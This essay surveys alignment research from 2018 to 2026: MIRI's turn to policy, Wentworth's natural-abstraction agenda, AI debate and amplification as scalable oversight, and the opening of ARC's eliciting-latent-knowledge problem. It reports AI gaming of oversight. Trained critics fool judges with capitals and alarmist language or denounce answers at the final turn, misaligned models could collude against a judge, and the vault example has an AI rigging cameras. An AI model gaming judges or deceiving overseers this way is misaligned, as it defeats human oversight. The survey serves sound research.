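In January 2024, MIRI (2024) wrote that the alignment field was "very unlikely" to make progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. MIRI wanted an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least the legal and technical means to impose a halt later.

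This judgment applied to everyone's research, not only MIRI's, and came with a rough time limit. In autumn 2023, most MIRI researchers were polled on when they expected AGI, and the median answer was in nine years, or about 2032. The mean was higher, at 14.6 years, because one person expected it to take 52.

MIRI gave three reasons for the change. First, the language models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and made it more plausible that building dangerous AI would take few new ideas. Second, researchers had made little progress on alignment relative to what was needed, and mostly worked on topics that avoided the core difficulties. Third, the public and policymakers had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had predicted, which was unrelated to the odds of research succeeding. The US Senate had even invited Bourgon to a forum on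 AI risk. In MIRI's newsletter, Stewart summarized the change as more pessimism about solving alignment in time and relatively more hope for agreements between governments.

MIRI still thought policy "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse. So an organisation in its position could have made the same switch without any bad news about alignment, if it had become hopeful enough about policy.

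Yudkowsky and Soares believed that people should not attempt technical alignment at their current level of intelligence, and should first find ways to enhance human cognition. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research programme, disagreed with the new priorities. She thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term and wanted more experimental work, including on safety standards that regulators could use.

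MIRI (2024) wrote in December that alignment research, including its own, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that an extinction-level catastrophe was extremely likely unless governments suspended work on the most advanced AI. The second claim is a forecast that depends on what governments do as well as on how well research goes.

Lack of money did not force the change. MIRI expected to end 2024 with $16 million in reserves, enough for just over two years, and it did not know whether the donors who had paid for alignment research would also pay for public campaigns. That MIRI was willing to risk losing them is some evidence that its leaders believed what they wrote. But they also thought the new strategy might be easier to fund, since the argument for it was simpler and less technical.

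Yudkowsky and Soares took the argument to a general audience in a 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title states their forecast, which applies to any builder of superintelligence and sets no date. The forecast assumes that superintelligence is built with anything like present methods and understanding, so a deep enough advance in alignment would make it inapplicable without proving it wrong. In the discussion of its fundraiser that year, MIRI (2025) told donors that its future projects would differ from anything it had done before, and that the book was the only real precedent for judging them.

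The agent foundations team stopped being central to MIRI's work well before the book. The team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, and MIRI made no effort to expand it. By 2024, however, MIRI was hiring for communications and for a new team on the technical side of AI regulation. MIRI had not softened its position by 2026, when it issued the call to stop development that Großmann criticises.

### How the reasons changed

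| Date | Slow research | Faster AI progress | Doubts about other agendas |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2018 | None; MIRI expected engineers to speed its work up | Many staff "somewhat alarmed" by recent machine learning | Making current systems more robust would still leave AGI too opaque to align |
| December 2020 | Main reason for dropping the 2017 research as top priority | No new system cited | Pessimism about most proposals, unchanged |
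| September 2021 | Alignment far behind what AGI would require | Simple systems improved surprisingly fast with more computing power | Most work fake, pointless or predictable |
| April 2022 | MIRI had not solved the problem | No new system cited | Neither Christiano's schemes nor interpretability would work in time |
| January 2024 | Little progress anywhere, including at MIRI | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Most work avoided the core difficulties |
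| December 2024 | Research "far too slowly" | No new system cited | Same verdict on the whole field |

Doubts about other people's research were present throughout the period, so they explain little of the change. The new factor in 2020 was MIRI's own failure, and in 2023 it was the language models. The first two columns overlap, however, because research is only "too slow" relative to a deadline. If MIRI had expected AGI in 2100, Soares might have called the same results a slow start.

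### Replies to MIRI

Some readers had wanted the change for years. One commenter on the January 2024 announcement (MIRI, 2024) called it "rational, timely, humble, and very useful". He agreed that alignment research was very unlikely to keep up with AI capabilities and concluded that people had to slow capabilities down.

The most detailed criticism came from Christiano, who had reviewed MIRI's work for Open Philanthropy in 2016 and later founded ARC. His *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) answered Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, which had set out the technical case for despair in June 2022. Christiano listed 19 agreements, then 27 disagreements. He accepted that AI had a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, that many alignment projects did not address the key difficulties, and that no current plan was especially likely to work without a lot of revision.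 But he thought Yudkowsky was far more confident than the arguments justified.

Christiano questioned how much MIRI's failure shows about the difficulty of alignment. He thought Yudkowsky judged alignment to be hard largely from his own experience of working on it. But he argued that society had spent very little effort on the problem, and that MIRI would probably fail at most problems that established research fields routinely solve. He concluded that "we mostly don't know how hard the problem is".

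By Bayes' theorem, MIRI's failure is stronger evidence that alignment is hopeless if MIRI would have had a good chance of solving a tractable problem. Suppose somebody starts out thinking alignment is equally likely to be tractable or hopeless, and that MIRI would certainly fail if it is hopeless. If MIRI had a 10% chance of success in the tractable case, its failure raises the probability that alignment is hopeless from 50% to 1/(1 + 0.9), or about 53%. If MIRI had an 80% chance, the probability rises to 1/(1 + 0.2), or about 83%. People who had believed MIRI's "very possible" in 2018 therefore had more reason to despair in 2020 than people who had never expected much from it. Yudkowsky had other grounds for pessimism, such as his argument that safety training would not carry over to smarter systems, and MIRI's record does not settle whether those were sound.

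Christiano challenged these grounds too. He agreed that humanity must get alignment right on the first attempt that really matters, but argued that researchers can learn from experiments before then. He saw nothing in foreseeable training methods that requires a sudden jump from weak to strong AI, so developers can keep training as intelligence gradually increases. He expected AI systems to speed up alignment research considerably before they became catastrophically dangerous, and thought people could check much of that work because verifying a result is usually far easier than producing it. He also accused Yudkowsky of concluding that because one version of a technique fails, every version that future researchers might invent will fail too.

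He replied that companies could build profitable AI without solving alignment, so they would not be forced to solve it before it was too late. Institutions may therefore fail to solve alignment even if it is easier than Yudkowsky believes.

*Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* (2026) revisited Yudkowsky's arguments four years later and prompted a long dispute. Yudkowsky had claimed that an AI trained for useful tasks will readily acquire abilities its makers don't want it to have. The essay rejected this because companies spend billions on training for particular skills and see much smaller gains elsewhere. A critic answered that training models on software also makes them better at legal work, and that nobody knows how to make them good at alignment research without making them better at everything. Commenters also disagreed about whether Christiano had predicted AI progress much better than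 Yudkowsky. One reported that Christiano now gave only a 40% chance to a slow takeoff, which he defined as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one.

Other critics wanted more theory. A commenter on the January 2024 update thought it possible to solve technical alignment within ten years, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever developed an original approach and many of them shared the same assumptions. The commenter compared them to the physicists who spent decades searching for the ether before Einstein developed a theory that didn't need it. The comparison shows that a field can look stuck just before a breakthrough, but it doesn't help distinguish such a field from one that really is stuck. John Wentworth, working outside MIRI, also hoped that new concepts would lead to a solution. Unlike MIRI's leaders, he gave odds of success and revisited them in public.

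## John Wentworth's yearly estimates, 2021–2025

Wentworth published *The Plan* in December 2021 and posted an update every December through 2025. Each post reports his progress, and some restate his odds of success, so readers can follow his confidence in the agenda over four years.

The 2023 version of *The Plan* has the fullest account of the agenda. Researchers would first understand agency and abstraction well enough to read a neural network's internal concepts reliably. They would then look among those concepts for a good goal, such as human values or corrigibility. Finally, they would rewrite the AI's goal so that its planning aims at that concept, a step Wentworth calls "retargeting the search". This step assumes that the AI contains a general-purpose search process, which looks for ways to reach whatever goal it is given. Wentworth acknowledged that trained networks might not contain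 one, but thought the interpretability tools would be very useful anyway.

He regards this sequence as the middle of a range of ways things could go well. He works on understanding abstraction because he believes the lack of that understanding blocks most of them. His research hardly changed when he broadened his choice of target in 2022 because, as he explained in *Plans Are Predictions, Not Optimization Targets* (2022), the new route ran into roughly the same obstacles.

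### Natural abstraction and natural latents

Wentworth's standard example of a natural abstraction is an ideal gas. Suppose somebody knows the position and speed of every molecule in a box almost exactly. Each collision multiplies the remaining error, so that knowledge soon becomes useless for predicting what any one molecule will do. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume of the box stay useful. A superintelligence would also start with some small error, so it could do no better than a person who knows those three numbers. Wentworth infers in the 2025 update of *The Plan* that these concepts are useful because of the gas itself, whatever kind of mind is studying it.

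The natural abstraction hypothesis extends this to everyday things. The hypothesis is that many different minds learning in the same environment end up with roughly the same concepts. If that is true of trees and people as well as energy, an AI's concepts should be translatable into human ones.

Wentworth and his collaborator David Lorell offer some evidence for the hypothesis. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must have mostly picked out the concept beforehand, and different neural networks seem to develop similar internal representations. One critic answered that the networks all learn from photographs and text that people made, so the similarity may come from shared data.

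Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, gave the idea a mathematical form. A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain its observations but does not observe directly. Let X₁ and X₂ be two parts of the world, such as two well-separated chunks of a gas in equilibrium. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

- **Mediation.** Given Λ, the two parts are independent: P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) · P(X₂ | Λ). To somebody who knows the temperature, the molecules in one chunk reveal nothing more about the molecules in the other.
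- **Redundancy.** Each part is enough to determine Λ: Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Either chunk reveals the temperature.

Many quantities meet only one of the two conditions. The bias of a loaded die mediates between two rolls, but neither roll alone reveals it. The colour of a bicycle is redundant across small patches of a photograph, but the patches may also share the lighting, so the colour alone does not make them independent.

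The main theorem concerns two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂. Each has a latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. If Alice's latent is also redundant, then it is a function of Bob's. Once the value of Bob's latent is fixed, X₁ and X₂ are independent, yet f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) must still always agree because both equal Alice's latent. Two independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so each value of Bob's latent determines the value of Alice's.

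Alice also needs redundancy to be sure of a translation. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since each trivially mediates, so Alice's latent must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

If Alice is a person and Bob is an AI, the theorem gives conditions that guarantee the AI's concepts contain the information in a human concept. Wentworth and Lorell proved that a version of this still holds when the conditions are only approximately true, as they usually are in practice. But some pairs of variables have no natural latent, and the guarantee applies only if both agents divide the world into the same parts. The theorem also doesn't show where to find the concept in a real network.

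### The estimates year by year

| December | Odds or outlook | What they refer to |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | "Better than a 50/50 chance" | The plan works before AGI kills everyone |
| 2022 | "Somewhat more optimistic" | The same |
| 2022 | 40% | Within one to two years, alignment research converges on decoding the internal language of neural networks |
| 2023 | About 10% | Ordinary training aligns AI by default |
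| 2024 | "Definitely below 50%" | A good outcome |
| 2025 | No new odds | |

In the 2022 update of *The Plan*, Wentworth said that his gut estimate a year earlier had been eight years of work, about three for the core theory and five for making it work in practice. The work would then finish around December 2029, two to seven years before his median date for AGI. His published odds were more cautious because he allowed for delays and bad surprises.

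The odds also depended on the field gaining a paradigm, meaning a general roadmap and a set of tools. Wentworth based his five-year estimate for this on a rough look at the rate of progress and a gut feeling. He thought one reasonably likely version would include a tool that measures abstractions the way a thermometer measures temperature, so that researchers could test directly whether a model has a concept of a tree or of human values.

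By December 2022, Wentworth's theoretical work had gone considerably faster than he expected, and applying it had gone slightly slower. He had hoped to have efficient algorithms for finding natural abstractions in simulated environments by mid-2022, but didn't. Attempts on the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, mostly failed, while an experiment on a small image network went well. He noted that theory running ahead of practice can be a sign of the theory losing touch with reality, but thought the difference was too small to worry about yet.

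He was optimistic that year mainly because of other people's research. He believed that he, Paul Christiano and Scott Garrabrant had arrived at roughly the same problem, and that interpretability researchers were approaching it through experiments. This raised his odds because he did not expect that he could direct the AI companies. In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, he wrote that large organisations mostly follow wherever ideas in the field drift. If alignment researchers converged on the right problem, he saw a strong chance that the major labs would follow and do much of the useful work.

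The 10% in the 2023 version of *The Plan*, which Wentworth repeated from an earlier post, refers to a route he was not working on, so it does not indicate a collapse in his confidence. In that route, developers train AI on human feedback, fix the problems they notice, and find that this is enough. He expected such an AI to acquire humanlike concepts, but doubted that the training would point it at the right one. People who rate answers make systematic errors, and an AI that learns to predict their ratings learns the errors too.

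In late 2023, Wentworth and Lorell tried to turn the theory into a product, an image editor. Users would change natural latents inside an image-generating network to make edits that match human concepts, such as moving one person's head. Wentworth and Lorell deliberately tried the quickest method at every step. After three to four months, the editor did not work very well and they had learned little from the attempt. They came to see it as a major mistake. They also spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics, with no notable results.

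A year later Wentworth lowered his odds because he had largely given up hope that the field would soon settle on a paradigm. He and Lorell estimated that they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel roughly on track. He called this plausible, since working with Lorell had already made him about three times as productive. By then his timelines had two peaks, one two to three years away and the other about ten years away.

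Wentworth's 2021 figure estimates the chance that the plan works, while his 2024 figure estimates the chance of a good outcome. A good outcome could happen without the plan, for instance if ordinary training turned out to be enough. But if the plan works, the outcome is good, so the plan cannot be more likely to work than the outcome is to be good. Wentworth's 2024 figure therefore implies that he also gave the plan less than a 50% chance. The size of the drop is unknown because neither figure is exact.

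The 2025 update of *The Plan* describes natural latents as arguably the only rigorous foothold on the core problem so far, and the search for the next one as "wide open, very exploratory". Natural latents identify which information matters at a distance, but not how a mind should represent it. For example, they might pick out temperature and pressure as the variables in a gas law without revealing the law. Wentworth and Lorell understood even less about how networks store the patterns they learn. Under Wentworth's private schedule from 2021, the core theory should have been finished around the end of 2024.

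### Critics and replies

*Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan, gave formal proofs of several of Wentworth's results and criticised the agenda's progress, relevance to alignment and methods. It noted that the theorems concerned infinite limits, and that nobody had run a major experiment after more than three years of work, even though Wentworth considered the hypothesis mostly empirical. Nate Soares of MIRI, who had independently arrived at the same hope for natural abstractions, found the technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming". He objected that a theorem about infinitely many variables doesn't apply to the concept of a window, because there are only finitely many windows.

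Wentworth agreed about the infinite limits and admitted overstating one claim because he was overexcited. He conceded that the finite case was harder than he had expected. But he defended his informal style, saying that he wanted to find the right answers quickly and that academic incentives push people to make their work easy to defend. He ran experiments only when he expected to learn something from them.

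Natural latents, which Wentworth introduced later that year, work for finite systems and tolerate approximation, which resolves the objection about windows. The complaint about the lack of tests has held up better. When a commenter reminded him in 2024 of his own warning about theory getting too far ahead of practice, he replied that applying the theory had been about as hard as he expected. He said the image editor had worked roughly as well as the small 2022 experiment, but that he and Lorell had set a much higher standard for it.

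Others wanted to see the theory applied to language models. Wentworth considers the field's focus on them a mistake, because text already consists of human abstractions and is far removed from the physical things he wants to understand. He also worries that findings about today's networks may not apply to later ones.

The most direct criticism came from a commenter on the 2025 update of *The Plan*, who argued that the results showed little progress relative to how close Wentworth had said he was. The commenter thought he had jumped from a few examples to a general theory and so treated very different kinds of concept as one. Wentworth had partly answered this criticism in 2024, when he said that his results far exceeded what he would have expected in 2020 from two people. Both claims can be true, since two researchers can exceed their own expectations and still be too slow to finish in time.

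The same commenter doubted that concepts such as love and humour, which may depend on how human minds work, would come naturally to an AI. Another thought it made no sense to retarget a mind's search, because a person's values are spread across drives, habits and principles, so there is no single place to write in a new goal. A third replied that people can plan almost as well for goals they don't have as for their own, which suggests planning can be separated from goals. The second commenter accepted this for a ten-minute task but doubted that any simple edit could keep somebody working for 50 years towards a goal that wasn't their own. If that is right, better interpretability alone would not make the last step of the plan work.

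### The five-year prediction

The stronger form of Wentworth's prediction was that the whole field would share a paradigm by December 2026, but he had largely given up on this two years earlier. The Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* entry estimates that the equivalent of one to ten people work on the agenda full time. The weaker form required only that Wentworth himself have a workable paradigm. At the end of 2025 he was still looking for a way to make further progress, so even this would have required an unusually good year. His last three updates all appeared in the final days of December, so he may still assess the prediction himself.

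## Shifting hopes for scalable oversight, 2018–2026

Paul Christiano, then at OpenAI, agreed with MIRI that people could not directly supervise an AI much smarter than themselves, but he thought they could supervise it with help from AI systems. By 2018 OpenAI's researchers had proposed two ways to do this, called amplification and debate.

### How amplification and debate work

Amplification builds a strong overseer out of many weaker ones. Beth Barnes, who worked on both proposals, explained it to AXRP (2021) roughly as follows:

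1. A person answers small questions, and a model learns to imitate the answers.
2. The person takes a harder question, splits it into small ones, gives those to the model and combines the results.
3. A second model learns to imitate this whole team, so it can answer the harder question alone.
4. The person now works with copies of the second model, and the cycle repeats.

Each cycle lets the model handle questions that need one more layer of splitting. Christiano compared the overseers to 20 people supervising one person very slightly smarter than any of them. He hoped the 20 could divide up the work of checking that person's decisions, and that they would still want the right things after many cycles. Some critics replied that getting 20 AI systems to form an aligned team that is smarter than its members is already the whole alignment problem.

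*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed training AI systems through a zero-sum game. Two systems each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which of them said the most true and useful things. The systems improve by playing against each other, as Go programs do. After training, developers can use the answers without running the debates.

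"AI Safety via Debate" (2018) gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The judge might have changed their mind after every statement, but only has to assess the last one. The debate follows a single path through a large tree of possible arguments. If Bob is a strong player, he attacks the weakest point of Alice's answer, so an answer that survives his attack would probably have survived the others too.

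The proposal rests on the claim that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". A liar has to support each false statement with another, and the opponent can pick whichever is easiest to expose. If the claim is true, both sides do best by telling the truth, and neither has to lie because both may give the same answer. Irving and colleagues said that only experiments could show where the claim holds. They worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear or fail to follow the arguments.

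### The analogy with complexity theory

Irving and colleagues modelled debate using complexity theory, which studies how much computation different problems require. They replaced the human judge with an algorithm that always finishes quickly, and imagined debaters with unlimited computing power. On its own, this judge can settle only easy problems. With one adviser, it can also settle problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check, such as sudoku puzzles. Adding an opponent who can raise objections lets it settle more problems, as does each extra round of replies. If longer questions get more rounds, the judge can settle every problem in a class called PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if doing so would take longer than the age of the universe.

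Suppose Alice claims to know how many prime numbers there are below 2¹⁰⁰, which has 31 digits. No judge could count them. Alice must also state how many are in the lower half of the range, which fixes her figure for the upper half. If her total is wrong, the figure for at least one half is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they repeat this until, after 100 rounds, a single number is left. The judge checks whether it is prime. Alice loses if her original total was false, though the judge has done only some simple arithmetic and one check.

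Irving and colleagues stressed that this was only an analogy, but it gave them hope that debate "could resolve AI alignment without sacrificing model strength", because the limit would be what the models could do rather than what people could supervise.

The one formal experiment in "AI safety via debate" (2018) used pictures of handwritten digits. Two debaters saw the whole picture and took turns revealing pixels to the judge, a small neural network that saw only those pixels. One debater had to argue for a wrong digit that it chose in advance. When the judge saw six random pixels without a debate, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest side won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was favourable to debate because a debater could choose a misleading pixel but could not lie about its colour.

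### What Christiano and Irving expected in 2018 and 2019

In a 2018 interview, Christiano said he thought it somewhat more likely than not that researchers could find a way to align AI built with something like existing machine learning methods, a prospect MIRI considered close to hopeless. He gave a 50–60% chance that hindsight would clearly favour his view over MIRI's, and a 10–20% chance that it would clearly favour MIRI's. These odds were on this broader question, not on whether debate would work.

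He called the power of debate "a very open question". He also thought that amplification and debate would very likely either both work or both fail, because they rely on the same facts about the world, so it is too optimistic to count them as two independent chances of success.

Christiano described two standards of success. He most wanted a method that researchers had principled reasons to trust and that would keep working as AI became more capable. A method that let people use AI safely on a few additional important tasks would also help, but only a little. He thought researchers should concentrate on the first standard while powerful AI was still some way off.

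Irving expected that somebody very smart with a better answer than his could explain their reasons to him, and he did not expect "magic in decision making". In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he described the ideal result of debate as the conclusion a person would reach after considering every relevant argument. He called this a goal, "but not something we're going to reach".

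Five months later, Christiano told Wiblin and Harris (2019), in *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message*, that there had been no big surprises and that his views had moved less over the past year than in earlier years. OpenAI's work on amplification and its work on debate were converging on similar experiments.

### A flaw that neither side can find

The biggest setback came from tests in which human debaters argued about physics problems that were too hard for the judges, which Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* in 2020. Dishonest debaters found many tricks, and the team found remedies for most of them. For example, some debaters made a vague statement early on and later chose whichever meaning suited them. With AI debaters, the remedy is to save a copy of the system when it makes the statement, so that the opponent can question a copy that doesn't know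 how the debate continued.

Researchers studying debate found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. A dishonest debater can build a long argument that contains a fatal error without knowing where the error is. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is false but can't find the error either.

Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test proves that it is not prime, but nobody at the time could find its factors. Suppose a dishonest debater argues that it is prime because it has no factors below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but could reliably identify a false one only by factoring the number.

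The same trick works in pure logic for any false claim F. The dishonest debater picks a statement A that both sides consider 50% likely, and makes two claims:

- A is true.
- If A is true, then F is true.

Because F is false, exactly one of these claims is false, and neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can defend each claim by splitting it in two the same way. After ten rounds of splitting, exactly one of the 1,024 small claims is false, so a judge who checks one at random has about a 0.1% chance of catching the error.

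An honest argument can look just like this, because it may also be long and depend on every step, and a dishonest opponent can insist that there must be a mistake somewhere. Every step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one. Barnes and Christiano did not expect the RSA example to fool anyone, because the honest proof there looks very different. But as far as they could tell, they could build arguments of this kind for all the physics questions they were studying. A judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater on it.

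Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debate could verify anything supported by steps that people can understand, even if the whole argument was too large for anyone to read. They concluded that this hope had been "overly optimistic". The complexity results had assumed debaters with unlimited computing power, who could always find the flaw. With realistic debaters, people can trust only arguments that are small enough to search for errors or that hold despite a few errors. Such arguments can still be too large for an unaided person to check, so debate would remain useful. But Barnes and Christiano believed that many important decisions have no such argument to support them. Experts' confidence often comes from long experience, which they can't turn into steps that a layperson can verify. Barnes and Christiano expected the same problem to limit amplification, since a person can also split a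 question into parts that the model can't answer.

Shorter timelines do not explain this loss of confidence. In 2018 Christiano gave a 15% chance that AI would make human labour obsolete within ten years and a 35% chance within 20. In a December 2021 AXRP interview, he gave 5–10% and about 25% for a similar milestone. He also guessed in that interview that the possibility of misaligned AI makes humanity's future 10–20% worse in expectation. That estimate covers the whole misalignment problem and does not measure debate's chances of success.

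### Attempts to repair the theory

Theorists first addressed the assumption of unlimited computing power. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates that an honest side can win with a manageable amount of computation, even if the dishonest side uses vastly more. But that amount can still be far too much in practice. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a short computation by an AI may become impossibly long when written out in steps a person can judge. Debaters then have to split it into parts and examine only a few, which brings back the problem of obfuscated arguments.

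In 2025 Irving, by then at the UK AI Security Institute, and two colleagues proposed prover-estimator debate. One system, the prover, splits a claim into smaller claims. The other, the estimator, gives a probability for each of them and doesn't have to say which one is false. The prover can challenge a probability it thinks is wrong, and the debate continues there. If there is one hidden error among the 1,024 claims, the estimator can give each claim a 99.9% chance of being true. A prover that doesn't know where the error is cannot show that any of these figures is wrong, so the estimator no longer loses just because it can't find the error.

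The repair's guarantee that an honest prover can win covers only stable arguments, whose conclusions don't change when the probabilities of the steps shift slightly. It doesn't cover long chains of reasoning in which every step matters. Suppose all 1,024 steps of an honest argument are correct, and a dishonest estimator also gives each of them a 99.9% chance of being true. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true appears to be 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 36%. One commenter who was very impressed by the mathematics still did not think it should greatly change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem.

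The first full test with trained language models was discouraging. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but present their results as a case of misaligned incentives.

### Experiments with weaker judges

The early experiments compared debate with "consultancy", in which a single adviser argues for an answer and the judge asks questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises three of them from 2023 and 2024, with people or language models as judges. Judges were less accurate with a consultant than with two debaters when the consultant had to defend the wrong answer half the time. Many errors with human consultants arose because the consultant obscured relevant evidence that an opponent could have pointed out. The comparison may overstate debate's advantage, since few people would rely on an adviser who is wrong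 that often.

None of these experiments trained models to debate, so they could not show whether training would make the models more truthful or only more persuasive. A 2023 attempt at such training had not significantly improved judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first success.

Hopes were still high at this stage. In *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, a talk about Anthropic's research on debate, Sam Bowman said he hoped that whenever people relied on an AI's answer, they would ultimately understand fully why it was correct.

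Experiments with 2026 models have had more mixed results. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate beat consultancy only if the judge was already capable enough. One successful pair had Claude Opus 4.6 as debater and Opus 4.5 as judge, a small capability gap compared with the one between a person and a superintelligence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) identifies two conditions for debate to succeed on code and logic problems. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs where debate made no difference, the judge checked far less often once a critic had spoken. A single critique gave most of the benefit, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. This fits poorly with the 2018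 theory, in which each extra round lets the judge settle harder questions.

People may be better judges than weak models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) draws this contrast in its title, but its results for AI judges vary. In one comparison, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.26% to 78.95%, a drop that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The two models were almost equally accurate without debate, so a judge's initial accuracy does not reliably predict whether debate will help it.

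Weak judges may benefit more from collaboration between models than from debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) had two models work through their disagreement together instead of competing. This beat debate by 6.3% on average for the weakest judges, but did worse than debate by 3.7% and 2.8% for two stronger groups. The paper's explanation is that weak judges find it easier to check an agreement reached step by step than to choose between two sophisticated opponents. If that is right, debate is least suitable where the gap in ability between judge and debaters is widest, which is the case it was meant for.

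### Debate as a way to train models

Two 2026 projects returned to debate's original purpose of training models. Both used mathematics problems with known answers. One model proposed a solution, another criticised it, and a third judged whether it was right.

*Research update: RL on Debate Games shows Proposal Accuracy uplift*, from July, used a judge much weaker than the debaters. Debate training produced more accurate solutions than training with the judge alone, but less accurate ones than training with the correct answers. The solutions kept improving even though the critic learned to attack every one in harsh, emotional language and the judge rejected correct solutions more and more often. In the longer version of the game, the critic would first agree with a solution and then denounce it in its final turn, when the other side could no longer reply. The researchers call the results "signs-of-life"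 because the published comparison used a single random seed and they had put more work into the instructions for debate than into those for the baseline.

In August 2026, Google DeepMind published *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. RLAIF is training in which an AI judge provides the reward, and reward hacking means winning the reward without doing the task properly. When a model trained against the judge alone, its reward kept rising while its true accuracy peaked early and then fell. With a critic, accuracy reached a higher peak and stayed there. In a post of the same title about the paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that debate closed about 45% of the gap between training with the AI judge alone and training with the correct answers. If those two methods had peaked at 60% and 80% accuracy, debate would have reached about 69%.

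DeepMind's critic also learned to fool the judge by using bold type, capital letters and talk of "catastrophic" flaws. This made accuracy collapse in early tests, so the team limited the length of the critic's visible statements. The paper's instructions to debaters set the limit at 150 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that a short limit may also keep out valid criticism that takes longer to explain.

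*Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* offers some support for longer debates. It selected the most successful of many attempts instead of retraining the models. Where this selection led models to exploit the judge, extra rounds of debate reduced the exploitation. But optimising both sides worked no better, within the margin of error, than optimising the proposer against a fixed critic. Part of the 2018 case for debate was that two opponents would push each other to improve.

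### Hard fuzzy tasks and what researchers now hope for

Nearly all of these experiments used questions with checkable answers, because researchers otherwise can't tell whether a method has worked. But people need oversight most on "fuzzy" tasks that have no quick test, such as judging whether a research idea is promising. Jan Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* in January 2026 that the company had not made much progress on hard fuzzy tasks, although its scalable oversight research had concentrated on them for a good part of 2025.

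Leike said Anthropic did not really know why the oversight methods had produced poor results. His best guess was that the fuzzy tasks for which it had trustworthy answers don't benefit from reasoning. If a model does no better on a task when it reasons at length, a method that works by improving or exposing its reasoning can add little. If he is right, the poor results reflect the choice of tasks more than the methods, which might still help on fuzzy tasks where reasoning does help. The guess is hard to check without trustworthy answers to tasks of that kind. Leike was nevertheless more optimistic about alignment as a whole than he had ever been.

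Researchers still have hopes for debate, but more as a partial aid than as a full solution. The 2018 proposal relied on a human judge and on the hope that both sides would be honest. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI systems to do the judging, while people design the rules and audit the results. They accept that the critic may lie, as long as the solutions improve. Their main aim is to prevent the bad behaviour that a model can learn when its training rewards mistakes. They do not expect debate to control models that are already misaligned, because two such models could easily work together to fool the judge. In the discussion of prover-estimator debate, one participant already expected language models to apply what they learn on checkable questions reasonably well to questions that are harder to check. For that participant, the value of debate depends on how few resources it needs to make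 this more reliable. Both positions are closer to the lesser of Christiano's two standards than to the one he thought researchers should aim for.

DeepMind's team still sees "substantial promise" in debate and plans to try it on fuzzy tasks. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest training small models with a small judge, then scoring the results with a more powerful judge not used in training. The stronger judge's scores would be treated as correct, so any error both judges make would go unnoticed.

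## The odds of eliciting latent knowledge, 2021–2026

Christiano left OpenAI to do more theoretical work, and by spring 2021 he was setting up ARC. After years on amplification and debate, he had concluded that the most severe difficulties would remain even if both methods did everything he hoped. An AI might still learn things about the world that people could not find out with reasonable effort, even with AI help. ELK is the problem of getting the AI to report those things.

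### Two reporters that pass the same test

The main example in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* is a vault that protects a diamond from thieves. An AI controls the vault's traps and other machinery. It uses a predictor, a model that takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. People rate examples of predicted footage, and the AI carries out the actions it expects to lead to footage they would like.

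Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might leave a fake diamond on the pedestal, and another might rig the camera to show a diamond that is no longer there. The footage looks fine either way, but to forecast it, the predictor must have taken the trick into account.

To get the information out, ARC considered adding a reporter, a part that reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" The obvious way to train a reporter is to collect situations simple enough for people to understand, have them answer the questions, and reward the reporter for giving the same answers. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly:

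- A direct translator finds the part of the predictor's calculations that represents the diamond's location and puts it into human terms.
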